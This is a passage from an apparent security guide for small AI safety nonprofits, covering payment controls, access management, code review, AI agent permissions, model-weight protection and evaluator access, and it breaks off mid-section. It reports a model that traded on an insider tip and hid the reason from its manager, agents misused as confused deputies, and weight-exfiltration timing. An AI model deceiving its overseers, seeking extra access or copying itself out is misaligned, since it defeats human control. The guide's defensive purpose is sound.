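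The best approach is usually to convert donated cryptocurrency into ordinary money as soon as it arrives, using an account on a regulated platform that two people control jointly. The proceeds then go into the bank account, where the usual controls apply. An organization that has to keep some cryptocurrency can use a multi-signature wallet, which releases funds only when more than one keyholder approves. If the director, the operations lead and the board chair hold one key each and the wallet requires any two, no single person can take the money, and losing one key does not lock the organization out. Most cryptocurrencies have a public record of transactions, so the bookkeeper can reconcile the balance without holding a key.

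### Hours and simpler substitutes

The hours below are rough estimates for a nonprofit with twelve staff, fifty payments a month and three cards. The substitutes come from the Charity Commission and the Office of the Washington State Auditor.

| Control | Who does it | Hours a month | Simpler substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approval of every transfer | Director | 1.5 | Approve only larger transfers in advance, and have someone review the rest afterward |
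| Confirming new payees and changed details | Bookkeeper | 0.5 | Read a report of supplier changes from time to time |
| Reconciling the accounts | Bookkeeper | 2 | None; the Charity Commission asks for this every month |
| Reviewing the bank statement and reconciliation | Treasurer | 1 | All board members read a list of transactions |
| Matching card statements to receipts | Bookkeeper | 1.5 | Anyone except the cardholder does it |
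| Approving staff expense claims | Director | 0.5 | One approver instead of two |
| Reviewing payroll | Treasurer | 0.25 | Compare the payroll with staff records periodically |
| Approving the director's expenses | Treasurer | 0.25 | None; nobody may approve their own claim |

The total is 7.5 hours, of which the bookkeeper works 4, the director 2 and the treasurer 1.5. The nonprofit would need some of this bookkeeping anyway for its annual accounts. Setting up the bank permissions and writing a two-page policy might take another day or two at the start.

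The Charity Commission accepts in its checklist that going without a control may be a reasonable risk given what the control would cost. In *Think you're too small to segregate duties?* (2021), the Office of the Washington State Auditor accepts oversight as a substitute where duties can't be divided. The overseer can be a board member, an outside accountant, or someone from a similar organization who accepts the same help in return. Two AI safety nonprofits could trade reviews, though each would see the other's salaries and suppliers. The second edition of the Washington guide offers more of these substitutes, according to *Download your copy of the new and improved Segregation of Duties Guide* (2026).

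For an office with only one accounting employee, the Office of the Washington State Auditor suggests that the employee prepare the payments and the reconciliation. A single overseer then signs the checks and reviews the reconciliation, using online access or an original statement that the bank mails directly. This is much better than having no overseer, but the same person still signs and reviews the checks. A nonprofit with twelve staff and an active board can avoid this by keeping the treasurer's bank access view-only.

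An organization that can't avoid giving one person too much control could consider insurance against employee theft, but it may cover only part of a loss. The finance chief in Dallas had to repay about $260,000 to insurance companies and $1.8 million to the charity, which suggests insurance covered about an eighth of the theft.

These controls depend on someone filling each role. *Woman Gets 6 Years After Defrauding 2 Nonprofits*, in The NonProfit Times, describes a nonprofit whose treasurer resigned in August 2019. Over the next six months, an employee stole roughly $57,000 through wires, cash transfers and checks on which she changed the payee's name. A second board member who already has view-only access can take over the monthly review the day a treasurer leaves.

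## Who should have access to code, credentials and computing accounts?

Staff should have only the access their current work needs, and no one person should be able to write a software change, approve it, put it into use and then delete the record. A small organization can arrange most of this through settings in services it already uses. It is harder to limit the administrator, who can usually change those settings. A second administrator, and a copy of the logs that neither administrator can edit, reduce this risk but don't remove it.

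### How a software change resembles a payment

Suppose an engineer at the same twelve-person nonprofit maintains the program that collects AI model test results. The engineer could add one line of code that also sends every result to a private server. The roles that could prevent this closely match the roles in a payment.

| Payment | Software change | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the payment | Writing the change | The engineer |
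| Checking and authorizing it | Reviewing and approving the change | Another engineer, or a researcher who can read the code |
| Releasing the money | Deploying the change, which means putting it into use | An automatic process that runs only after approval |
| Recording and reconciling | Keeping and reading the logs | A separate system that neither engineer can edit, and someone who reads it |

Deployment is the easiest role to separate, because software can do it. METR's 2025 audit report describes a system that deploys each change automatically once a colleague has approved it, and leaves a permanent record in the version history. Engineers then don't need everyday logins that can alter the live system directly. The setup needs only two people, one to write a change and another to approve it.

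Code-hosting services can enforce the review. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how an organization can protect the main version of its code so that changes enter it only after approval. Three of the settings matter most here:

- At least one other person must approve each change.
- Someone other than the person who made the latest edit must approve that edit. Otherwise, the engineer could get approval for a harmless change and add the extra line afterward.
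- The rules apply to administrators too.

The third setting is off by default, so administrators can skip the review. In a small organization, the administrator is often the engineer who writes most of the code, and the review rule would then apply to everyone except the person with the most access. GitHub offers these protections for private code only on paid plans.

Even with the third setting on, an administrator can turn it off, add the change, and turn it on again a minute later. The nonprofit could automatically notify the director and another engineer whenever someone edits a protection rule. These edits should be rare enough that it is worth asking about each one.

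### Signing in

With central sign-in, staff use one account to reach email, documents, code and cloud services. This gives the organization one place to set rules and one account to close when somebody leaves. It also makes each account more valuable to a thief, so accounts need strong protection.

The best protection against phishing is a hardware security key, a small device that proves the user's identity to a website. It responds only to the genuine site, so if an engineer types a password into a fake login page, the thief still can't log in without the key. Google's *Security best practices for administrator accounts* calls these keys the most secure form of two-step verification. It also advises administrators to register a spare and keep it somewhere safe, since losing the only key can lock them out.

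Managed devices add a second barrier, because someone who steals a working login would still need an approved laptop. The organization installs software that enforces updates and security settings on its laptops, and its services refuse logins from other machines.

Programs use stored credentials because they can't tap a physical security key. The safest stored credentials expire quickly. If a researcher accidentally publishes one that lasts an hour, it will probably be useless by the time a stranger finds it, whereas a permanent one works until somebody notices the leak and revokes it. Quick expiry helps less when a thief controls the machine that requests new credentials, because the thief can take each one as it arrives.

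The table shows what METR had in place with about 30 staff, according to its audit report and its METR post of February 2026.

| Control | What METR had | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Central sign-in | Accepts only FIDO2, the standard that security keys use | Theft of keys that programs use |
| Managed devices | Most services accept only preapproved devices, and only approved applications run on METR's computers | Work on machines METR doesn't manage |
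| Access by role | Each person's job determines what they can open | Roles that are broader than the job needs |
| Administrator accounts | Dedicated accounts with Google's strongest protection program | Misuse by the administrator |
| Access reviews | Every quarter | Misuse between reviews |
| Removal of leavers | Within three days | A dismissed employee who acts the same day |
| Monitoring | Logs from most platforms go to a central system, which escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours | Copying that takes minutes |

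These are strong controls for an organization of METR's size. But the auditor examined only whether they were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, not whether they worked over the following months. The audit also left out the separate environments where developers experiment, and personal servers such as the one that held METR's stolen key.

### Old access and departing staff

People tend to accumulate access. A researcher who helped with payroll software for a month may still be able to open it two years later. Martin and Mercer (2025) call this privilege creep in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, an article in the journal of the UK defense think tank RUSI. They note that it often happens because nobody cancels old access rights when a person changes roles.

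A quarterly review can correct outdated access. Someone exports the list of users from each service and asks every project lead whether the people listed should still have access. For twelve people and ten services, this might take two hours. The administrator can prepare the lists, but someone else should confirm the administrator's own access. METR treats its reviews as a backstop and makes the vast majority of changes when people join, change roles or leave.

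A small organization should set a same-day limit for closing a departing employee's accounts, and for a dismissal it should remove access as the meeting begins. Twin brothers at a Washington software company lost their jobs during a remote meeting in February 2025. They immediately began attacking the company's systems and deleted about 96 databases of US government information over several hours, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Closing their accounts the next morning would have met METR's three-day limit but would have been too late to prevent the deletions. METR may well act faster than its limit in practice.

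After closing the central account, the administrator should also end any open sessions, cancel the person's program keys, change any shared passwords, and lock the laptop remotely. If anyone suspects wrongdoing, someone should copy the laptop's contents before wiping it. When it announced the charges, the Justice Department alleged that the brothers' laptops had been wiped before they were returned.

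The charges also allege that, about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, one brother asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. An organization can prepare for this by copying its logs, as they are written, to a separate account that the administrator can't edit. At the twelve-person nonprofit, an outside security firm could hold that account. The copy can't prevent someone from deleting data, but it can show who did it and what needs restoring.

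### Treating computing accounts like bank accounts

A dishonest insider could spend from a cloud or AI model account more slowly than the outsider who stole METR's key did. A private project that cost the nonprofit $80 a day would look much like research.

Giving each project its own key makes this easier to see and lets the organization cancel one key without stopping everyone's experiments. In this hypothetical month, the operations lead compares the provider's usage record with the experiments each team had planned.

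| Key | Planned | Provider's record | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception tests | $6,000 | $6,300 | The team repeated one run |
| Interpretability | $2,500 | $2,400 | None needed |
| Shared tools | $500 | $2,900 | Nobody has one |

The total is $11,600 against a plan of $9,000, an overrun of 29%. If everyone had shared one key, that could have been mistaken for a busy month. Separate keys show that one of them used almost six times its budget. As with bank statements, the provider should send the record directly to someone who did not do the spending, though the researchers will usually have to explain the charges.

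A spending cap limits the loss before anyone checks usage. If the shared tools key has a cap of $150 a day and someone checks usage weekly, a thief can take at most $1,050 between checks. The cap should be based on the project's plan, and a second person should approve any temporary increase for a large run. Alerts at 50% and 80% of the budget should go to the project lead and to someone outside the project, because a dishonest project lead would ignore them.

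Some cloud accounts have no hard spending cap, because providers' budget tools often send a warning without stopping anything. A limit on the number of machines can cap spending instead. If an account can rent no more than eight graphics processors at $3 an hour each, they can't cost more than $576 a day.

For model accounts, the organization can route requests through its own proxy, a program that passes requests from staff to the provider. METR's proxy already checks a token with every request. A proxy could also add up each project's spending and refuse requests above a limit, without giving researchers the provider's key. Building one takes engineering time, so it makes most sense where the provider offers no spending cap and the account is large.

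A spending cap does not constrain anyone who can raise it. METR has separate roles for system administration and billing administration, which is a sensible division if different people hold them. At the twelve-person nonprofit, the operations lead could control the caps and leave the machines to the engineers.

### When one person administers everything

A sole administrator creates two problems that need different solutions. The organization may lose access if that person is ill, leaves or dies, and nobody else can check what the person does.

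An organization with only one administrator can lose access to its accounts even if that person is honest. GitHub's *Maintaining ownership continuity for your organization* warns that projects can become inaccessible if the only owner is unreachable. If nobody else can reset a Google administrator's password and the simpler recovery options are off, Google asks questions such as when the organization opened its account and how many users it has, and requires proof of control over the organization's internet domain. In many small organizations, only the missing administrator can provide that proof, so a second person should always have access to the domain account.

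Three common arrangements can help, and each introduces a risk of its own.

| Arrangement | If the administrator disappears | If the administrator is dishonest | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second administrator | Work continues immediately | A colleague can see alerts and reverse some changes | One more person with full access and one more account to steal |
| Sealed emergency credentials | The organization can get back in within hours or days | Helps regain control afterward, but reveals nothing beforehand | Someone may misuse them, or they may fail when needed |
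| Outside provider | The provider can take over | The provider may notice, if it reads the logs | The provider's own staff become insiders |

Google and GitHub both recommend having at least two people with top-level access. Google says each should have a personal administrator account and a separate ordinary account for daily work, so that opening a malicious email doesn't put full control of the organization at risk. Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices* also recommends separating the top-level account from the people who manage cloud resources day to day.

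Unlike two approvers at a bank, two administrators can each act alone, and on GitHub one owner can demote another. A second administrator is still useful because they can notice what the first one does. Google can email one administrator when another changes something, so a dishonest administrator knows that a colleague will probably find out. This works only if the second administrator can understand the alerts. A researcher with some technical knowledge may need only an hour or two a month to review them.

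Sealed emergency credentials are logins that nobody uses in ordinary work. Microsoft recommends at least two such accounts, with security keys in fireproof safes at separate locations. It advises exempting the accounts from rules that could block a login. This exemption makes them unusually powerful, so every use should trigger an alert and a review. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes. They should also change the combination of any safe when someone who knows it leaves.

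A remote organization of twelve may have no office in which to keep two safes. It could instead give the board chair the security key for one emergency account and the treasurer its PIN, then swap the roles for a second account. This follows the principle in Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* that opening the credentials should take more than one person. The quarterly test is essential because a sole administrator could quietly disable the accounts, and the board would otherwise find out during the emergency.

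An outside provider brings skills that a small staff may lack, but its customers can't see who works for it. The company that employed the twin brothers served more than 45 federal agencies. Both men had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, and the company dismissed them when it discovered one brother's conviction. A nonprofit should ask how a provider screens and removes staff, require named accounts, and have every provider login reported to someone inside the organization.

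For most organizations of this size, the best combination is a second administrator plus sealed credentials. An outside provider is more useful for keeping and reading the logs than for administering the systems. It can do this without the power to change anything, and it gives the organization a check on both administrators.

### AI agents that use staff accounts

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a cloud account. The quickest way to set one up is to let it use a researcher's login. The agent can then do anything the researcher can, including things its work doesn't require, and its actions appear in the logs as the researcher's.

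*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, describes a scenario in which a company gives an AI purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

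In another scenario, an agent that installs updates has permission to edit files throughout the company's computers. An employee outside the IT team, who can't delete the firewall logs directly, asks it to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs," and it does both. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

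An agent might also cause harm without anyone directing it to. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model traded on an insider tip, despite having information that the company disapproved of such trades, and then hid the reason from its manager. They caution that such behavior need not involve intent in the human sense. They also suggest that an agent could gain more access by persuading a manager that it needs it to finish its work. Researchers already make such requests honestly, and a busy administrator may approve an agent's request just as readily. The researcher responsible for the agent should therefore make the request, and the access should expire.

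The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, the narrowest permissions that allow it to do its task, and credentials that expire when the job ends. They also recommend limits on its use of resources. For an agent that runs experiments at the twelve-person nonprofit, this could mean:

- an account named after the agent and the researcher responsible for it
- permission to read one project's code and write to one results folder
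- a model key with a cap of $200 a day
- no ability to change its own permissions or edit the logs
- a person's approval before it deletes important records or sends data outside the organization

Giving AI agents their own accounts can create a loophole in code review. If an agent submits a change, the engineer who instructed it may count as the second person and approve it, even though no other human has reviewed it. The organization needs a rule that whoever directs an agent counts as the author of its work.

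The agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve moderate-risk actions, with a human added for high-stakes ones. Martin and Mercer similarly propose having models from different companies check one another. These checks may catch errors, but two agents configured by the same engineer are not independent as two employees are. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots.

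The guidance says organizations should use agents only for low-risk, nonsensitive tasks. A research group that studies how agents behave will find that hard to follow, but it can keep risky agents in isolated test environments with no staff credentials. None of this advice is based on trials showing that it reduces incidents. Martin and Mercer describe the evidence on insider risk as weak for both people and AI systems, and they say access controls always have gaps. Narrow permissions are useful mainly because they limit the damage whether an agent is mistaken, manipulated or misused.

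### What these controls cost in research time

Most of these controls take little time once they are running. Touching a security key takes seconds, and researchers rarely notice a spending cap that matches their plans. Separate keys, automatic log copies and prompt removal of departing staff's access also take little time. These controls should apply to everyone, since a single weak account can expose colleagues' work.

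Code review takes much more time. If the nonprofit's engineers make 20 changes a week to shared code and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes five hours a week, plus the time engineers spend waiting. Some of that time is recovered because reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes that could spoil an experiment. But reviewing every short script researchers write to test an idea would waste time, and reviewers could start approving changes without checking them, as can happen with payments. The nonprofit can require review only for shared tools, code that handles credentials, and anything that outsiders can reach.

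A list of approved applications can be just as disruptive, because AI researchers often install new software. METR applies such a list to all its computers, which is reasonable for an organization that regularly handles developers' secrets. An organization that mostly works with public models could require the list only on laptops used for sensitive projects. It could also limit other controls to those projects, such as separate access permissions for each model's test results, extra encryption and separate copies of code. METR lets its core team see its general analysis code and makes a restricted copy for each evaluation.

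Researchers also need somewhere to work quickly, or they may use their own accounts. The nonprofit can provide a cloud account that holds no sensitive data, has a spending cap of perhaps $100 a day, and requires no review. A researcher can then start a server in minutes, and the cap limits how much anyone could steal. Researchers would need a review before connecting the server to other systems or opening it to the internet.

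## How should a small organization protect model weights?

A small organization should match its protection to the harm a stolen copy could do, and avoid holding any copy whose theft would be a disaster. Public models need no secrecy. For its own sensitive models, the organization can keep few copies, require two people to approve an export, and limit how much data leaves the server. Such a limit greatly slows the theft of a large model, but it does much less to protect the small files that research often produces. A developer's unreleased weights should stay with the developer, because an organization of thirty people can't run the defenses that experts recommend against insiders.

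### What a thief would gain

The harm from a stolen copy depends on what the thief could already do without it.

| What the organization has | What a thief gains | Sensible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, unchanged | Nothing | No secrecy |
| Its own model, with no dangerous skills | An early look at unpublished research | Ordinary access controls |
| Its own model, with dangerous skills | Whatever the thief could not have trained alone | Few copies, two approvals, limits on outbound data |
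| A developer's unreleased weights | A model that only the developer could run before | Hold no copy |
| Access to a developer's model, without the weights | Answers and internal data that help to imitate or attack it | Named accounts that expire |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, leaves out public models because guarding one copy of a freely available file has no value. An organization should still check that its download matches the publisher's file, since an altered copy could spoil its experiments.

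Many research models start from a public one. Researchers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. Some train it to misbehave, for instance by hiding errors in the code it writes, so that they can test whether a monitoring tool catches the errors. A thief who stole such a model would mostly gain a tool that writes faulty code, so the theft would be less dangerous than it sounds.

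A model that no longer refuses harmful requests is more useful to criminals, but they can make one themselves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the think tank RUSI, describes WormGPT, a 2023 tool whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned a public model on data about malware. Stealing a similar model from a nonprofit would do little more than save a criminal some work. The risk is much greater if the nonprofit started from a stronger model than the public can get, or trained on material that outsiders lack, such as experts' answers about making pathogens. Researchers should work out which case applies before training begins, because a training run saves copies of the model as it goes.

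Weights borrowed from a developer are the hardest case because a leak harms someone else and nobody can undo it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the model files, and the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection.

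### Which of RAND's levels can thirty people reach?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Security staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Possibly one person |
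| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Someone qualified on call at all hours, in-house or external |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | At least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | About 100 people |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | At least as many as SL4 |

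RAND offers these levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels, and some thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

An organization with thirty staff can meet SL1 with ordinary good practice. SL2 is demanding but plausible. It requires keeping weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypting them, logging every sensitive action in a record that nobody can edit, searching for stray copies, and hiring outsiders to test the defenses. RAND considers a standard cloud provider's guarded data centers physically secure enough for SL2. METR's security keys and central logs, described in the previous section, meet some of these requirements.

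A small organization cannot meet SL3 in full, since two dozen security staff would be four-fifths of its workforce. But SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a nonprofit that met SL2 in full could still have no real defense against a dishonest colleague. It should therefore add the cheaper SL3 measures aimed at insiders, such as two-person approval and limits on copying. These would not bring it up to SL3, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

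Most work since 2024 has focused on the highest level, SL5, which RAND then considered impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It would keep weights in isolated "enclaves," each inside a single building, require two people to authorize critical operations, and place a physical limit on how much data can leave. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defenses for later versions. The task force behind the draft includes people from AI labs, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program with the same goal. RAND has also extended the levels to algorithmic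 insights.

The draft standard is still out of reach for a small nonprofit, because it is meant to stop attackers who might spend $1 billion on one operation. Large developers may not be very far ahead. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She noted that no public source states this, so it is an informed guess.

### Keeping copies few and exports rare

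A small organization can prevent insiders from leaking model weights by not holding the weights itself. If researchers need a developer's unreleased model, they can often log in to the developer's servers, run their tests there, and take out only the results. The developer's larger security team then guards the weights. However, the developer may see the tests, which could help it train later models to pass them, and the researchers' usual tools may not run on its servers. These drawbacks are usually worth accepting for an unreleased model.

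Access to model weights should end when the work that requires it ends. Hurel and colleagues list accounts that stay open after the authorized period as a separate risk, and recommend credentials that expire automatically. For a three-week test, the accounts should stop working on the last day without anyone having to close them.

An organization should keep a list of every copy of its own sensitive models, since there may be more than anyone expects. A training run that saves a 140 GB model every hour produces 24 full copies in a day, and automatic backups may duplicate them all. RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers can't freely copy them. Its examples of security failures include a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

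At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights and no more than 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. In a staff of thirty, the first cap would still let two-thirds of the staff make copies, and the second would exclude nobody. Two or three people with the power to copy is a more sensible number. An export could then work like this:

1. The researcher writes down which file is going where, why, and when they will delete the copy.
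2. A colleague from outside the project checks the request and grants permission to download for one hour.
3. The server logs the transfer, and the colleague confirms the deletion on the agreed date.

Nobody has permission to download at other times, and a second administrator should receive an alert whenever the permission changes.

Requiring a second person also protects against manipulation. RAND points out that a spy doesn't have to reveal who they work for and can tailor a story to the target's beliefs. For example, a spy could tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, as many people in AI safety do, that leaking a file would slow it down. Having to explain the request to a colleague gives the target a chance to notice that the story doesn't make sense.

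An export rule does little if researchers can already read the whole file. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, gives full access to the weights. It suggests three alternatives:

- tools that the security team has checked and that return only narrow results
- a server on which researchers can run any code but from which little data can leave
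- a computer with no network connection, in a room where nobody may bring storage devices

The offline computer is probably the simplest choice for a small office with one very sensitive model. A remote team would need the server.

### How long a theft takes

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Copying it over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second takes about 31 hours. Fine-tuning often produces a much smaller file that contains only the changes to the original model. If that file is 1 GB, copying it over the same connection takes about 13 minutes.

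The table compares a fast office connection, the 10-megabit limit, and a limit of 400 KB an hour, which RAND gives as an example for SL3.

| File | Size | 1 gigabit a second | 10 megabits a second | 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 40 years |
| Same model compressed to four bits per parameter | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 10 years |
| Fine-tuning file | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 104 days |

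A theft that takes 31 hours can be stopped, but only if somebody is watching. A thief who starts at 6 p.m. on Friday finishes at 1 a.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. RAND also advises assuming that the thief will take the compressed version, which still performs well and could be copied overnight. As a further safety margin, it recommends treating the useful part of a model as at most a tenth of the file's size. By that rule the thief needs 14 GB, which takes about three hours to copy.

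Limiting the total amount of data that can leave works better than limiting the transfer speed, much as a monthly cap on payments works better than an approval threshold. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month. One researcher would then need almost three years to take the compressed model, or about a year if three worked together.

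The same quota would let a researcher take the entire fine-tuning file in a month. RAND's other suggested limit, less than 1% of the weights' size in a year, would allow up to 1.4 GB, which is also enough to take the file. If the original model is public, the thief can download it and add the stolen changes, so the fine-tuning file contains everything that was secret. Storing only the full 140 GB version doesn't solve this, because someone who can run code on the server can subtract the public model and recover the changes. To protect a fine-tuned public model, the organization has to rely mainly on two-person approval, narrow tools or an offline computer. RAND warns that limits on outbound data may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

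RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Their value probably depends on the research. A group that studies what models write would hardly notice a 1 GB quota, because ten thousand test transcripts of 5 KB each total only 50 MB, even before compression. But a group that studies models' internals would reach it almost immediately. If a model has 80 layers that each produce 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, saving all of them for a passage of about 600 words fills 1 GB. That group should analyze the data on the server and export only the results.

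Monitoring can catch some of the transfers that a quota allows. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving the server match an incoming request, and reports that Anthropic limits outbound data. A small organization could start with an alert for any transfer above 100 MB from the folder that holds the weights. This would catch the fine-tuning file unless the thief split it up, so the alert should count each person's daily total.

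### How much access outside evaluators need

Organizations that test developers' models for dangerous abilities want deep access because shallow tests can miss them. Developers worry that every outsider with deep access could leak information. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They believe these correspond to three standards mentioned in the code, though this reading is not official.

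| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates |
| AL2 | See some internals, such as the probabilities behind each answer | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | See all internals | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | Step changes, or a release that depends on the results |

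The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces the risk of false reassurance. A model's safeguards can hide its abilities, so an evaluator who can only prompt the model may report that a dangerous ability is absent when it is merely blocked. Access to internals lets evaluators look for it more directly. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

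Giving evaluators deeper access to a model increases security risk because it reveals more about the model. Evaluators who study its safety filters learn how to get around them, and those who see the probabilities behind its answers may be able to work out its size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan an attack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

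Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think developers can manage the risk with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and separation of duties. This is plausible, but they argue by analogy, without data on how often evaluators leak. The LLaMA leak shows that sharing with researchers can go badly wrong, but Meta gave researchers the weights themselves. An evaluator can instead study a model's internals through an interface that never sends the weights. Much of the disagreement is easier to settle if developers decide separately whether to give deep access and whether to hand over a copy. A small evaluator should usually ask for more access but turn down the copy. However, Charnock and colleagues say that some tools for protecting sensitive data are still too slow or burdensome to use reliably at scale.

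### Who is responsible for what

RUSI's framework is meant to match each kind of access with its risks, and each risk with someone responsible for reducing it. It covers only closed models, whose weights are not public. Hurel and colleagues developed it with 39 experts, mainly through three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. The table shows some of Hurel and colleagues' ratings, which they describe as indicative.

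| Evaluator's access | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure | Access left open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |

Even letting people query a model carries some risk of theft, because someone can ask many questions and train another model on the answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. They give no rating for read access left open too long, which is hard to accept because a forgotten account that can read weights is plainly worth closing.

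They then list technical, procedural and contractual controls for seven risks. The developer alone is responsible for all the technical controls and for one set of procedural checks, which cover who needs access and what those people ask the model. The developer and evaluator share the rest. The list has no separate entry for tampering, even though the ability to change a model received the highest ratings.

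This division of responsibility suits small evaluators, because developers have more security staff and control the systems that hold the weights. But it could leave evaluators with too little responsibility. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for security keys and multifactor login. A developer can require these on its own systems, but it can't stop a researcher at another organization from leaving a working key on a personal server, as happened at METR. Regardless of the agreement, the evaluator has to protect its own laptops, accounts and stored results.

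Before accepting access, a staff of thirty should agree with the developer in writing on a few points:

- which named people may use the model, and for which tests
- where they may store transcripts and results, and when they must delete them
- how quickly each side must report a leak or a lost credential
- who checks that every account has closed when the test ends

The evaluator should put one person in charge of these promises and have a second person check at the end of each project that they were kept. If it can't spare two people, it should ask for less access or leave the test to another organization.

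## How should sensitive research and confidential information be restricted?

A small organization should limit a few kinds of information to named people, leave everything else open to all staff, and set a date for reconsidering each restriction. Technical limits protect files better than ideas, because a person can remember an idea and repeat it anywhere. The main way to protect an idea is to tell fewer people. However, errors last longer when few colleagues can see the work, and secrecy rules can discourage staff from reporting a danger.

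### Four kinds of information

| Kind | Example | Who a leak would harm | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' secrets | Test results for an unreleased model | The developer, and later the organization if it loses access | Staff running the test |
| Hazardous findings | A reliable way to remove a model's safeguards | The public | The project team and a reviewer |
| Personal and donor data | Salaries, job applications, donors' bank details | The people concerned | Operations staff, the bookkeeper and the treasurer |
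| Ordinary drafts | A half-written paper | Usually nobody | All staff |

The four kinds also differ in who can lift a restriction. A developer decides when its own secrets may be released, and the organization has to keep them even if it considers them harmless. The organization decides whether to release its own hazardous findings, which is harder because it has no outside instructions to follow. Personal data rarely needs to be released, and it is usually safest to delete old records such as three-year-old job applications.

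Some material is both a developer's secret and a hazard, such as a test transcript in which an unreleased model writes working instructions for making a pathogen. The transcript is still hazardous after the developer releases the model, so the restriction shouldn't end on the release date.

Ordinary drafts should stay open to everyone on staff. Restricting them protects very little, and people who see a warning label on every document soon stop reading the labels.

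### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

At the strictest transfer limit in the previous section, 400 KB an hour, stealing a full model would take 40 years. A 500-word description of a new technique takes up about 3 KB, so the same limit would let someone send more than 130 of them an hour. A researcher who understood the technique could also explain it in conversation, without sending any files.

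The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) studied this problem for companies that build the most advanced AI. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A safety organization's hazardous findings may be different, since a way to remove safeguards doesn't improve a model, but they are often just as easy to put into a few sentences.

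According to the RAND report, four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect: how compact it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from how a system behaves. Valuable insights can be simple. For example, the attention mechanism behind today's language models is simple enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts to list 44 ways to steal insights. Six were not in RAND's earlier study of model weights, and two of those matter most to a small organization. One is exploiting former employees, who may not realize that what they remember is confidential. The other is elicitation, or drawing out information through apparently innocent conversation. For example, a stranger at a conference might confidently misdescribe how someone tests models, hoping that a researcher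 will correct the mistake. The experts considered leaks through people the most serious threat, and thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

An administrator can close a departing researcher's account but can't remove what the researcher knows, so most protection has to come before anyone learns the secret. After that, the organization depends on people's honesty, their ability to recognize what is confidential, and any written agreements they have made.

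### How METR handles an unreleased model

METR has published an outline of its confidentiality system as of February 2026. An unreleased model that a developer has asked it to test would go through roughly these steps:

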